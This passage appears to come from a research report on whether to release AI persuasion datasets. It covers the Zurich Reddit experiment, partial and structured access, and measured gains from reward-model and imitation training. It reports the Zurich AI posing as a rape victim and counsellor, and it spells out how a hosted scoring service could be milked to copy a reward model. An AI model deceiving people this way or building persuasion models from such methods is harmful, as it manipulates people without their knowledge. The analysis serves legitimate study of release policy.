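People who consented to a study of political attitudes may also not have agreed to help train a model that changes those attitudes. Researchers can name model training in the consent form for new studies, but not for old forum posts, whose writers never joined a study. Hoang and colleagues, who reuse the Change My View corpus and a set of experimental ratings, assume that the original researchers met ethical standards and refer readers to the earlier papers. That assumption may be too trusting. Retraction Watch's *Do you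 need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* cites a 2021 review of research using Reddit data in which only 13.9% of the studies mentioned an ethics board or anything similar.

Many people also delete what they post. Reagle (2023), in *Even pseudonyms and throwaways delete their Reddit posts*, found that users of three Reddit forums on sensitive topics deleted roughly half of their submissions, most of them within the first week. A researcher who downloads a post before its author deletes it still has a copy, and publishing the corpus gives everyone else one too. The Zurich team handled this better than a fixed archive can, by dropping posts that later disappeared, which left 478 of the 1,061 it had commented on.

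Participants' consent can resolve the privacy objection, but it does not make the data less useful to a propagandist.

### What became of the Zurich data

The dispute over the Zurich data was about consent. The university's ethics committee reviewed the plan in April 2024 and called it "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. The researchers told nobody on the forum, which bans undisclosed AI content, until they wrote to its moderators in March 2025.

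The moderators informed users in late April. Their announcement, which the AI Incident Database preserves as *META* (2025), says the AI had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. It also says the researchers had switched from the values-based arguments the committee had reviewed to personalised ones, without going back to the committee.

It is unclear who was responsible for the experiment. In Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the university says that the researchers were responsible because the lead researcher started the experiment after leaving the university in September 2024. But the draft cites the university's ethics approval, and the moderators report that the university's ethics commission gave the lead researcher a formal warning. Zurich's data protection commissioner told Swissinfo that the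 apparent profiling of users was a concern, but the office had not opened a formal investigation.

The moderators asked the university to prevent publication, arguing that the researchers had obtained the results unethically and that publishing them would encourage others to do the same. The commission replied that it had no power to forbid publication and that suppressing the work was "not proportionate to the importance of the insights". In the exchange the moderators published, neither side discusses whether someone could use the data to train a more persuasive model.

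Reddit then announced that it would make formal legal demands. The researchers apologised and said they would not publish the results and had permanently stopped using the dataset. The university described this as the researchers' own decision.

Much of the material survived anyway. heise online's *Unwanted AI experiment on Reddit* reports that journalists had archived examples before Reddit removed the accounts and their comments. The moderators had also listed 13 accounts while they were still active and invited users to read the accounts' comments and see which had earned deltas. Anyone who saved those pages has a small persuasion dataset. The public link to the draft had stopped working by 30 April, and Retraction Watch replaced it with a downloaded copy in *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

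Respecting the forum's wishes was a good reason to withhold the data, but the draft's main claim, that AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones, is still in circulation, and outsiders can't check it properly without the dataset. The claim is worth checking because the human figure is an average over everyone who replied directly to a post, including people who made little effort, and some of the AI's success may have come from its invented life stories.

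### Companies and states that already have the data

Critics of withholding reply that it leaves the knowledge with those best placed to abuse it. OpenAI has an agreement to train its models on Reddit content, and in early 2025 it used posts from Change My View to test how persuasive its models were, according to Retraction Watch. Any large chatbot company has far more conversation logs than a university could collect, and governments can pay for their own experiments. If academics keep their data secret, these organisations lose nothing, but the public finds it harder to learn how persuasive the organisations' systems can be.

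Shevlane and Dafoe anticipate part of this reply. They accept that some states could probably do the research themselves, but they object to judging a release only by its effect on the most capable attackers, since many others have less talent and computing power. They also apply this reasoning to defenders. A company like Facebook employs many AI researchers and could probably make the relevant discoveries itself, so it too gains little from publication.

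A release therefore matters most to groups with fewer resources. It could help small propaganda and fraud operations, but also university researchers, journalists and the volunteers who moderate forums like Change My View. These defenders may still lack the means to turn the data into protection, which weakens the case for releasing everything. They have a stronger claim to information that lets them hold companies to account, and Shevlane and Dafoe warn that secrecy could make laboratories' work harder to scrutinise. But the public can learn how persuasive a company's model is, and how researchers measured it, without getting a reward model that would help someone build another persuasive model.

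## Partial release and structured access

Partial release can work because checking a study and training a model on it often require different files, as in the DebunkBot case. A team can publish the ratings and code but withhold the text of the conversations. This works less well for findings about the text, such as how many factual claims the AI made or how many were false. To check those, outsiders have to read the conversations, which are also the training data.

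### Forms of limited release

| Form | What an outsider can verify | What could be trained from it | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate data with code | Whether the reported results follow from the averages | Almost nothing | Very low | Errors in screening or merging are already inside the averages |
| De-identified tables without text | Screening, exclusions and effects based on ratings | A model of who is easy to persuade, but not of what to say | Low | Rare combinations of traits identify someone; measures taken from the text go unchecked |
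| Study materials without results | Whether a new study finds the same thing | Little, though any prompts work at once | Low for the team, high for anyone repeating the study | A different result doesn't show which study was wrong |
| Gated download | Everything | Everything | Staff time to assess applicants | One recipient lies or leaks, and nobody can recall the copy |
| Secure analysis room | Everything, including the text | Little, if staff check what leaves | High | Few people can use it; staff miss something in the output |
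| Hosted scoring service | How well the reward model predicts | A copy of the reward model | Moderate, for as long as it runs | Users collect scores and train on them |
| Private test items | Very little without trusting the host | Nothing while the items stay private | Low | Testing a company's hosted model sends the items to that company |
| Delayed release | Everything, but late | Everything, but late | Very low | Errors stand in the meantime, and the data may still be useful to persuaders |

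Teams use the word "aggregate" loosely, to mean either one average per experimental group or one row per participant. An outsider who has only the group averages can check little more than the arithmetic. Participant rows also make it possible to check who was left out and why, as was needed in the DebunkBot case.

Such tables can still help a persuader choose targets. Costello and colleagues ran experiments in which AI models argued for or against conspiracy theories. They pooled four studies and used machine learning to predict how far the AI could move each person. The gap between the effects of arguing for and arguing against was about 17 points for the least movable quarter of participants and 39 for the most movable. People who trusted AI moved more and frequent users of AI moved less, while politics, age and religiosity made no reliable difference. However, the predictions relied mainly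 on survey answers, and a persuader would need to know how much each target trusts AI, which is harder to find out than their age or party.

Removing names and free text doesn't make a table anonymous. In the corrected DebunkBot archive, Costello and colleagues replaced participants' identifiers with new codes and withheld the key, but they describe the data as de-identified rather than anonymous because an unusual combination of answers may make someone stand out. The fuller package on Zenodo is also public, so splitting the files between two repositories doesn't restrict who can access them.

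A gated download restricts access to a dataset only until the first approved person receives the file. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA language model to researchers who applied, and within about a week someone had posted them online. A persuasion dataset is far smaller and easier to pass on. Recipients can ignore the agreement they sign as easily as they can ignore a licence.

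In a secure analysis room, the files stay on the host's computers. Approved researchers work there, in person or through a remote connection, and staff inspect any results before release, allowing a table of averages but not a transcript. A cheaper option is to have outside researchers send a program, which the host runs on the conversations before returning the totals. Either way, researchers can check measures that depend on the text without getting a copy of it. Staff would have to watch for large outputs, since a trained model also counts as a result and releasing it could give away much of the data's value.

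If developers know which claims or topics a persuasion test uses, they can train a model to do well on those without it learning anything general. Keeping some test items private makes the score more meaningful, but outsiders then have to trust whoever holds those items.

Delaying release is easy to arrange and suits data that loses its value quickly, such as ratings of arguments about a past election. But it postpones outside checks, and a two-year delay would have put off the DebunkBot correction.

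### The UK institute's decision

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, ran the large British experiments with Oxford and other universities. In the accepted paper, Hackenburg and colleagues share all the aggregated data and analysis code needed to reproduce their results on GitHub and the Open Science Framework. They withhold the raw conversation logs, citing privacy. They refer readers to the GitHub repository for current information about access, so it is unclear from the paper whether a researcher could apply for the logs.

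These logs include the 56,283 conversations that trained the team's reward model, so anyone with the logs and the ratings could train another. AISI reports in its summary of the study, *How do AI models persuade?*, that larger models gained less in persuasiveness than models trained on "validated examples of persuasive conversations". Hackenburg and colleagues also warn in the paper that people with limited computing power could use their methods to get round companies' safeguards, but they mention only privacy in their data statement.

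The reason for restricting a release matters because a release designed only to protect privacy could still help persuaders a great deal. The team could delete everything participants wrote and publish the AI's messages with the attitude change for each conversation. Some messages would repeat personal details and need editing, but the model wrote most of the political argument. The edited file would protect participants fairly well, but it would also be very good data for training a persuasive model.

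Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, report 18,978 conversations in which AI systems competed with human persuaders, from ordinary survey workers to world debating champions. They released the data needed to reproduce every reported result, the analysis code, measures computed from the transcripts, and 24 example transcripts. An institute policy bars them from sharing the other transcripts with third parties. They explain that transcripts often contain personal data and that transcripts marked with persuasion outcomes could be used to train persuasion models, citing the 2025 study for this risk.

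As described, the policy makes no exception for approved researchers. If it also covers earlier studies, the 2025 logs are closed to outsiders too. This is partial release without structured access, because outsiders get a generous set of tables but cannot apply to see the text.

With those tables, a reader can recompute the main finding, that the AI beat every group of human persuaders. The explanation, that the AI made more fact-checkable claims, is harder to check. It made about 37 per conversation, and about 12 when the researchers limited it to human message lengths and writing speeds, which also removed its advantage over the best debaters. Across the conditions, the number of claims closely predicted persuasion. But an automated system extracted those claims from the transcripts. If it recognised claims more easily in the AI's tidy prose than in a debater's hurried messages, part of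 the difference between the AI and the humans would come from the counting. In the 2025 study, GPT-4o's counts correlated well with professional fact-checkers' counts (0.87, where 1 is perfect), which is reassuring, although the researchers ran that check themselves. Twenty-four transcripts are too few for an outsider to repeat it properly. The institute could run an outsider's counting program on the full collection and return only the totals, without sharing any transcripts.

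The prompts are less restricted than the transcripts. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues include the exact system prompts in their supplementary material, and in the attitude experiments the models followed the information-based strategy that the 2025 study had found most effective. Publishing the prompts is easy to defend, since telling a model to use facts is an obvious idea. But with the prompts public, withholding the transcripts mainly hinders people who want to train a model, not just prompt one.

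The same study suggests that marked transcripts are of little use to a human reader. The researchers gave 43 elite debaters a coaching tool for two four-hour sessions. It showed them their own earlier conversations, how far each one had moved the other person, and what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards the debaters were about one point more persuasive on a 100-point scale, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. A consultant would probably also learn little about persuasion from reading a few dozen logs. But the institute's policy is about training models, which can learn from tens of thousands of conversations.

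### What other evaluation teams publish

Google DeepMind has focused mainly on helping others repeat its work. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a nutritional supplement. About two-thirds discussed it with the model, which had a hidden goal, and the rest read cards with arguments for one side. The researchers publish their protocols and the text of the cards, and ran the experiments on a platform whose code is public. Google DeepMind (2026) describes the release as everything needed to run human studies with the same method, and hopes it will help protect people and advance the field.

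Other researchers can use the cards and the protocol to repeat the study with a different model or in a different country, but they can't use them to find a mistake in the original analysis. Akbulut and colleagues report in a footnote that they found and corrected one such mistake, a data filtering error, and adjusted their results on how manipulative tactics relate to participants' choices.

Akbulut and colleagues also say they aim to release their data, to support research and to help others evaluate models for manipulation. If they included the conversations and their outcomes, the result would be a persuasion dataset of about 6,700 conversations. That is roughly an eighth of the number used for the UK reward model, but the conversations cover money and health as well as politics, so a fraud group might prefer them. In about half of them, the model was told to use manipulative tactics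 such as appeals to fear or guilt. Knowing which conversations these are may be less useful than it sounds, because the model told to manipulate was often no more effective than the model given only a goal.

OpenAI has published much less about its Change My View test. The system card for its o1 series, a safety report that accompanies the new models, gives a score for the probability that people find a model's reply more persuasive than a randomly chosen human reply (OpenAI, 2024). By this measure, OpenAI placed GPT-4o and three o1 models between the 80th and 90th percentiles of humans. It concluded that none was clearly superhuman, which it defined as above the 95th percentile. Nobody can train a more persuasive model on percentiles alone, but readers also cannot use them to check how good the human replies were or how much the judges disagreed.

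OpenAI's later *o3 mini system card* says that the company ran its two human persuasion tests on a near-final version of the model and judged that the results still held for the version it launched. That may well be right, since the changes were small, but readers have to take the company's word for it.

*It's the Thought that Counts* (2025), from the research organisation FAR.AI, tests without human participants whether models will try to persuade someone on 600 topics, some plainly harmful. One model acts as the persuader, another plays the person, and a third judges whether the persuader made an attempt. With GPT-4o in all three roles, it tried to persuade on 64% of the harmful topics and refused on 28%. With other models as the judge or the simulated person, GPT-4o's attempt rate on these topics ranged from 56% to 74%. Anyone who has the topics and the instructions can repeat such a test,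 paying only for computing. The test measures whether a model attempts persuasion, not whether it succeeds, so publishing the results reveals very little about what changes minds. However, a developer who knows the topics can train a model to refuse those in particular, which is a reason to keep some of them private.

FAR.AI researchers also worked on the conspiracy experiments, where the team was far more open. Costello and colleagues publish the exact prompts in their supplement and let readers browse all the conversations in a web application. These include conversations in which a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards argues that conspiracy theories are true. The application makes it easy to see what participants were told, but it offers hardly any protection because a simple program can copy whatever it displays.

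Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) likewise posted the data and code for *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* in a public repository. David Rand is an author of both papers and of the 2025 British study, which suggests that the differences come at least partly from the institutions that hold the data, not only from what individual researchers think is safe.

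### Structured access

Toby Shevlane described structured access in a 2022 book chapter. People debating whether to publish AI research had mostly treated models and code as information, which a developer either releases or keeps. Shevlane pointed out that a model is also a tool, which people can use without owning. Under structured access, the developer keeps the model on its own computers and lets others use it through an interface. For this to work, the developer has to restrict what users can do and stop them from getting around the restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering the model.

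Unlike a licence, this arrangement lets the host enforce its conditions technically and withdraw access from someone who breaks them. The secure analysis room applies the same idea to data, and a scoring service applies it to a reward model.

The British team's reward model looks like a good candidate for hosted access, since the team has no weights to release. Other researchers could use the service to test whether the model gives higher scores to long replies or false claims. Such tests would be worthwhile because using the model to select replies made open models slightly less accurate. The service would return only a number, not participants' words, so it would protect privacy well.

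### Why a scoring service leaks

The scores that the service returns can be used as training labels. Suppose an outsider has a small open model write 20 arguments for each of 500 claims and submits all 10,000 for scoring. Each group of 20 forms 190 pairs, so the scores are enough to label 95,000 preference pairs. The outsider can use these pairs for preference optimization, or train a second reward model to imitate the service's, without access to the original conversations or weights.

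These labels could be more accurate than individual human ones. Under the assumptions used earlier for noisy ratings, one reader per argument identifies the better of two arguments 64% of the time. If the service got 75% of such pairs right, matching its accuracy would take about four readers per argument. At £1 per rating (five minutes at £12 an hour), this would cost £40,000 for 10,000 arguments, which a free service would save. However, the copy would inherit any systematic errors in the hosted model.

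The host can limit queries, but honest users need a lot of them. Estimating how often the service ranks arguments correctly, to within 3 percentage points, takes roughly 900 pairs with known outcomes, or 1,800 scores. Suppose the host therefore allows each account 2,000 scores a month. A propagandist who used the service for best-of-k selection, with 12 candidates at each of seven turns, would need 84 scores per conversation and could hold about 24 conversations a month, too few for a campaign. But someone who wants to copy the model could collect 10,000 scores in five months, or in one month with five accounts, and then use the copy without any limit.

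Giving less precise answers doesn't solve this. The host could hide the scores and reveal only which of two arguments the model scores higher, but each answer would then give the user a preference pair. This would slow copying, because fully ranking 20 arguments takes at least 62 comparisons in the worst case but only 20 scores. The host could also return only the average score for a batch of 100 replies, but a user could change one reply, resubmit the batch, and multiply the change in the average by 100 to get the difference between the old and new replies' scores. Rounding the averages and rejecting similar batches would make this harder, but would also make the service somewhat less useful to honest users.

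A safer service would refuse to score new text. The host would keep a set of conversations that were not used to train the reward model, with their real outcomes, and outsiders could ask how accurately the model predicted those outcomes for long replies or a particular political issue, for example. They could check the main claims about the model without getting labels for their own arguments, but they could not try out unusual arguments to find faults that the host's conversations don't reveal. Letting a few vetted researchers score a limited number of new arguments, with monitoring, seems a reasonable compromise for that work. The limit would have to be small compared with the number of scores needed to train a useful copy of the model, and the host would have to estimate that number by trying to copy its own model.

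### Who gets access

Under every form of structured access, somebody has to decide on applications, and the natural candidate is the team that did the study. As with data shared on request, that team may turn down its critics, and even a fair-minded team will tend to favour projects it understands. Open data avoids this because researchers don't have to justify their ideas in advance. Communication researchers, for example, have used the public DebunkBot transcripts to study how participants understood the chatbot, a question the original experiments weren't designed to answer.

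Supporters of structured access can reply that a journal, a data archive or an independent panel could decide on requests instead of the team. It could use published criteria, work to a deadline, and publish its refusals with reasons. Trying to find errors in the study should be a sufficient reason for access. These arrangements would remove much of the conflict of interest, but researchers would still have to ask permission.

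Unequal access is harder to fix. Application systems favour people with a university post, a legal department to sign the agreement, and a supervisor whose name the panel recognises. Journalists, forum moderators and researchers in poorer countries often have none of these. Excluding them would also weaken the research. In Google DeepMind's study, responses differed significantly in 22 of 24 comparisons between Indian participants and those in the UK or US, so findings checked only by British and American researchers may miss what happens elsewhere. It would help to offer free remote access and to let people who can't get approval to see the text submit programs to run on it. Publishing the participant-level tables to everyone would help most, because researchers would then need to apply only for questions about the text.

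Controlled access also takes staff time. If a careful review takes five hours and 100 people apply each year, the reviews take 500 hours, or almost a third of a full-time job, not counting the time needed to check results that leave a secure room. A national institute can staff this, but a university team usually can't, because its grant ends and the student who knows the data leaves. A shared archive could use the same staff for many studies and keep the data available after the original team has moved on.

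A review system only makes sense for a dataset that would substantially help a persuader. A persuader could collect a few thousand ratings of short essays again for a few thousand pounds, and the reviewers' time might soon cost more than the data did. A team with a dataset of that size would do better to remove personal details and publish it. Secure rooms are better suited to large collections of conversations with measured outcomes. Few teams have these, so one or two shared facilities could probably hold them all.

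## How much persuasion data improves a model

Two teams have trained models on persuasion data and measured how much more the models persuaded people. In the larger test, training on the data increased attitude change by about two percentage points for open models and by less than one for commercial models. The smaller test used Anthropic's public dataset, and its results are harder to interpret. Other researchers have trained models to persuade AI listeners, which is much cheaper but doesn't show that the models would persuade people.

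### The British training experiments

Hackenburg and colleagues gathered their training data in the first of three experiments and tested the trained models in the other two. Participants answered three questions about a political position, each on a scale from 0 to 100, talked with a model for nine minutes on average, and answered the questions again. A control group chatted with a model about something harmless, such as dogs or working from home. The effects below are differences between the two groups' final answers, so they exclude any shift from answering the same questions twice.

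The second experiment compared four versions of two open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and with 405 billion parameters. The first version was trained to hold ordinary conversations but not to persuade. The second was trained to imitate 9,270 of the most successful conversations. In the third, a reward model trained on 56,283 conversations picked the best of 12 drafts at every turn. The fourth combined both methods. The team also used the reward model to pick among drafts from commercial models, with 12 drafts per turn in the second experiment and 20 in the third experiment.

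| Model | No persuasion training | Imitation | Reward model | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 5.9 | 6.7 | 9.0 | 9.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 7.6 | 7.8 | 9.8 | 9.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 8.4 | – | 8.1 | – |
| GPT-4o of August 2024, second experiment | 8.6 | – | 8.4 | – |
| GPT-4o of August 2024, third experiment | 8.6 | – | 8.9 | – |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 11.4 | – | 11.5 | – |
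| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 10.5 | – | 11.8 | – |
| Grok-3 | 9.1 | – | 9.7 | – |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 | 11.8 | – | 12.7 | – |

*Attitude change in percentage points, compared with the control group.*

Across the two open models, the reward model added 2.32 points (95% confidence interval 1.89 to 2.75). Imitation added 0.26 points (−0.17 to 0.69), so any benefit was small. The smaller model gained the most from the reward model, which raised its persuasive effect by 51%. It became more persuasive than a 405-billion-parameter model that had no persuasion training and took about 50 times as much computation to build. It matched the August 2024 GPT-4o but was still well behind GPT-4.5 and the later GPT-4o.

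The small model also relied on a large commercial reward model, a version of GPT-4o, to score 12 drafts before each reply was sent. Someone who wanted to avoid detection by OpenAI would have to train an open reward model on the same conversations. That would probably work, but the team did not test it.

For the commercial models, the average gain was only 0.63 points. There was no gain in the second experiment (−0.08) and a gain of 0.80 in the third. The extra drafts explain little of this difference, since going from 12 drafts to 20 should increase the gain by only about 15%. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that commercial models benefit less because their drafts are more alike, so the reward model has less to choose between.

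The researchers also think their method understates what a reward model could do. They randomly assigned one persuasion strategy to each conversation, and every draft in that conversation followed it. The reward model could pick the best of 12 stories, for example, but it could not pick a list of facts over a story. Someone using a reward model to persuade people would have no reason to restrict it this way.

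Even so, a persuader can get a gain of this size in other ways. Telling a model to argue with facts and evidence added 2.29 points over a basic instruction to be persuasive. The two releases of GPT-4o differed by about 3 points without any persuasion training, and the researchers attribute this to changes in OpenAI's general training. So someone who uses a commercial model might gain more from switching to a better one than from the whole British dataset.

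Participant profiles added still less, raising attitude change by 0.43 points on average and by about 0.9 points for open models whose reward model also used the profile. Records of how people reacted to each conversation therefore seem to help a persuader more than descriptions of who those people were.

### The cost in accuracy

The reward model lowered the open models' share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points, but made no detectable difference for commercial models. Hackenburg and colleagues had GPT-4o with web search rate every factual claim from 0 to 100, and counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50. Before persuasion training, about 71% of the small Llama model's claims and 77% of the large one's counted as accurate.

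Imitation raised accuracy by 4.9 points, probably because the models were copying better-informed ones. The team had excluded conversations by the weakest models, and most of the remaining examples seem to have come from GPT-4o, whose claims were accurate about 85% of the time in the first experiment.

The loss of accuracy looks more like a side effect of making more claims than the cause of the extra persuasion. The reward model favoured replies with more factual claims, adding about one claim per conversation for the open models, and a model that makes more claims may run out of true ones. When the researchers told the large Llama model to make things up whenever that would help, the share of accurate claims fell by 2.5 points, but attitude change did not increase. It was slightly lower, though the difference could be chance. The loss of accuracy is still a problem for anyone who trains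 a persuasive model for a good purpose, such as correcting conspiracy theories, because the reward model gives no warning when accuracy falls.

### Best-of-k selection in numbers

A simple calculation shows why the same method helped some models much more than others. Suppose a model writes k drafts of a reply, and the drafts' true effects on the reader follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The reward model's scores also follow a bell curve, and their correlation with the true effects is ρ. A ρ of 1 means perfect scores and a ρ of 0 means useless ones. The draft with the highest score lies, on average, c_k standard deviations above the mean score, where c_k depends only on the number of drafts. Part of that lead is error. Only the fraction ρ carries over to the true effect, so the expected gain is

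c_k × ρ × σ.

The value of c_k is 1.63 for 12 drafts and 1.87 for 20. The table gives the percentage-point gain from choosing the best of 12 drafts.

| Correlation of scores with true effects (ρ) | Drafts vary by 2 points (σ = 2) | Drafts vary by 0.5 points (σ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The right-hand column probably applies to commercial models, whose drafts are more alike. Writing more drafts is an inefficient way to make up for this, since going from 12 to 100 raises c_k only from 1.63 to 2.51.

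The calculation covers a single reply, but the British conversations lasted about seven turns. The gains from each turn probably don't just add up, because a later reply goes to someone whose view has already moved. If they did, 2.32 points over seven turns would be about 0.33 points per reply, which is what a ρ of 0.1 gives when drafts vary by 2 points. The example shows that a reward model can be wrong about most individual replies and still make a whole conversation noticeably more persuasive.

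The effect of a release depends on how ρ changes with the amount of data. While a reward model is still inaccurate, ρ should grow roughly with the square root of the number of rated examples, because random errors in what the model has learned shrink at that rate. Anthropic's dataset is about a fourteenth the size of the British one, so by this rule a reward model trained on it would have a ρ about 3.8 times lower, and a gain of 2.3 points would shrink to 0.6.

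This estimate is crude. The loss would be smaller if the British reward model was already close to the best achievable accuracy, where extra data helps less. It would be larger if the British records are more informative per person, which seems likely. Participants there could give single messages a thumbs-up, and the logs include everything they wrote back, while Anthropic's rows have only two ratings on a seven-point scale. Neither team trained the same reward model on samples of different sizes. Anyone with a large collection could easily run that experiment, and other teams could use the results to estimate roughly how many rated conversations they can publish before the data becomes useful to a persuader.

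### Training on Anthropic's dataset

Dalmiere and colleagues tested what someone can do with the smaller public dataset. They also used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, but it wrote single texts instead of holding conversations. In their experiment, 835 American adults read texts about ten political questions, such as whether Puerto Rico should become a state and whether the penny should stay in circulation. Participants rated their agreement with a position on each question before and after reading.

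The participants were in five groups. One read neutral texts, another read texts by GPT-4, and the other three read texts from successive stages of the Llama model's training. The first stage trained it on web pages that promote conspiracy theories, the second trained it to imitate the arguments in Anthropic's dataset, and the third used preference optimization on pairs of arguments that the team had built from the ratings. All the texts except the neutral ones were adapted to the reader's age, politics, values and other details.

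| Text by | Average change in agreement |
|---|---|
| Neutral text | 0.056 |
| Model trained on conspiracy pages | 0.103 |
| The same model after imitation | 0.178 |
| The same model after imitation and preference optimization | 0.185 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 |

Imitation increased the average change in participants' agreement by 73% over the conspiracy-trained model. Dalmiere and colleagues report a Cohen's d of 0.30, which is the gain divided by the standard deviation of participants' changes. If the agreement scale ran from 1 to 5, like the study's scale for political orientation, the gain would be about 1.9 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The gain was much larger among people who initially disagreed (0.146) than among those who already largely agreed (0.019).

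Preference optimization added almost nothing (d = 0.03), but each of these groups had only about 175 people, so the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.18 to 0.24. The upper end is not far below the gain from imitation. The researchers note that the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the two models were equally persuasive.

The gain from imitation is hard to interpret. No group read texts by an ordinary Llama model, so nobody knows whether the final model was more persuasive than the one the team started with. The model had just learned to write like a conspiracy website, and it may have improved only by learning to write a sensible short essay again. Any collection of competent essays might have had the same effect.

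This stage apparently did not use the ratings, so the study's one clear gain came from the part of the dataset that is easiest to replace.

The result for GPT-4 is also hard to believe. Its texts moved readers no more than the neutral ones did, but in the British study a single 200-word message by GPT-4o moved people by 6.1 points. Dalmiere and colleagues suggest that a general-purpose model needs personalization or careful prompting to persuade, but they had given GPT-4 both a persuasive prompt and the readers' profiles. Perhaps GPT-4 wrote unusually cautious texts, or something about the procedure reduced their effect. If it was the procedure, the comparisons between the other groups may be inaccurate too.

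Another analysis in the paper doesn't match the averages in the table. For a reader with a typical starting attitude, GPT-4 is about 0.13 ahead of the neutral text, and the preference-optimized model is about 0.12 behind the imitating one. Both differences are close to zero in the group averages. Somebody may have mixed up the group labels in one of the analyses. The team has posted its data on Zenodo, so an outsider could check.

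Dalmiere and colleagues did not preregister (publicly record) their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. They call this an oversight and say they had decided on both in advance. The British team preregistered its three experiments.

### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Imitation is the only method both tested, since the British team did not try preference optimization and Dalmiere's team did not train a reward model to predict persuasion. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the British team found a gain from imitation of 0.8 points, and the published standard errors imply a margin of about one point either way. Assuming a 1-to-5 scale, the 1.9-point gain that Dalmiere's team found could be as low as 0.5. Both studies are therefore compatible with a modest benefit from imitation in a small model.

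Comparing the British and French values of d would be misleading. The British reward model's 2.32 points come to a d of about 0.15, half the French figure for imitation, but Dalmiere and colleagues averaged each person's answers across ten topics before calculating d. Averaging cancels some of the random variation between answers, so the same shift produces a larger d.

If imitation did work better in France, the difference in baseline models is the most likely explanation. The British models had first trained on 100,000 ordinary conversations and could already argue competently, so they had less to learn from good examples than a model that had just trained on conspiracy pages. The format may matter too. A model that learns to write essays like its examples has learned the whole task, but replies that succeeded in one conversation may not persuade someone who raises different objections.

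Copying the best British conversations achieved so little because the method of choosing them was noisy. Hackenburg and colleagues predicted each participant's final attitude from their initial attitude, the issue, and traits such as age and politics. They then kept the quarter of conversations in which people had moved furthest beyond the prediction. This accounts for known differences between people, but not for some of them happening to be more open to persuasion that day.

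Judging by the study's standard errors, individual results scattered by about 16 points around the prediction. Suppose the conversations' true persuasiveness had a standard deviation of 2 points. The correlation between a conversation's result and its true persuasiveness would be 2/16, or about 0.13. The top quarter of a bell curve averages 1.27 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen conversations would truly be only about 0.3 points better than average (1.27 × 0.13 × 2). A model that copied them perfectly would gain no more than that, apart from anything it learned from a stronger model's style. The team's estimate of 0.26 is close to this, although the 2-point spread is a guess.

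The reward model learned from equally noisy results, but it had all 56,283 of them, so much of the noise could average out. This is probably the main reason a large persuasion dataset is more useful for training a reward model than for providing examples to copy. The University of Zurich team's experiment on Reddit also suggests that copying examples is less effective, since the version of GPT-4o that imitated successful comments did worse than models given only instructions.

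Preference optimization should benefit from averaging too, but Dalmiere and colleagues had little to average because few of Anthropic's readers changed their views enough to meet the team's threshold for a pair. Nearly every pair must therefore depend on one unusual reader. The model had also already imitated the same arguments, and the researchers suggest it may have learned most of what it could from the dataset that way.

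Their experiment could not have detected a small benefit anyway. Under the same assumption about the scale, the margin of error for preference optimization was about ±1.3 points, while the square-root rule gives a gain of only 0.6 points for a reward model trained on this much data. Distinguishing such a gain from zero would take groups roughly five times as large, and doing so reliably would take even larger ones. The French result therefore shows only that Anthropic's ratings didn't produce a large improvement, and they could still be useful for training.

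### Reinforcement learning with AI listeners

Collecting human reactions to arguments is expensive, so several teams have replaced people with language models. One model writes arguments, another simulates a listener and outputs an agreement rating, and reinforcement learning rewards the first model for raising that rating. Public persuasion datasets provide the debatable claims this training needs.

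In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Zirui Cheng and Jiaxuan You trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on about 2,700 items from four persuasion datasets, including Anthropic's dataset and the Change My View discussions. They used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the listener. With a single message, the persuading model shifted the listener by −0.01 on a seven-point scale before training and by 0.03 after. With three rounds of argument, training increased the shift from 0.21 to 0.38. The much larger DeepSeek-R1 shifted the listener by 1.27 without persuasion training.

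The trained model also did better with two listeners that weren't used in training, so it had not just learned the weaknesses of one. But the choice of listener mattered more than the training. A single message from DeepSeek-R1 moved the Llama listener by 0.23 points and a Mistral listener by 1.48. At least one of the two must be a poor guide to how people react, and the experiment doesn't show which.

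In *ToMAP*, Han, Liu and You (2025) got larger gains with a more elaborate method. Their persuader first lists objections the listener might have, and a separate small model estimates how strongly the listener holds each one. They trained two 3-billion-parameter models on topics from Change My View and tested them on those topics and two other sets, one of them from Anthropic. They measured agreement with both the claim and its opposite, because language models sometimes agree with both.

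| Persuader | Qwen 2.5, 3 billion parameters | Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No persuasion training | 11.8 | 12.4 |
| Imitation of its own successful conversations | 12.5 | 12.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 14.6 | 21.8 |
| Reinforcement learning with predicted objections | 17.5 | 24.4 |

*Average shift in the AI listeners' agreement, on a scale from 0 to 100.*

GPT-4o scored 12.5 on the same test. Imitation again added little, this time without noise from human raters, and models that learned from failures as well as successes did better. The gains did not carry over to every listener, so the averages support the British result less than they seem to. With plain reinforcement learning, the Qwen model became more persuasive to the listener it had trained with but less persuasive to Phi-4, which it had not trained with. Its shift with Phi-4 fell from about 21 points to 16.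 Some of what it had learned evidently worked only on particular models. The version with predicted objections recovered the loss, but it was hardly more persuasive to Phi-4 than the untrained model.

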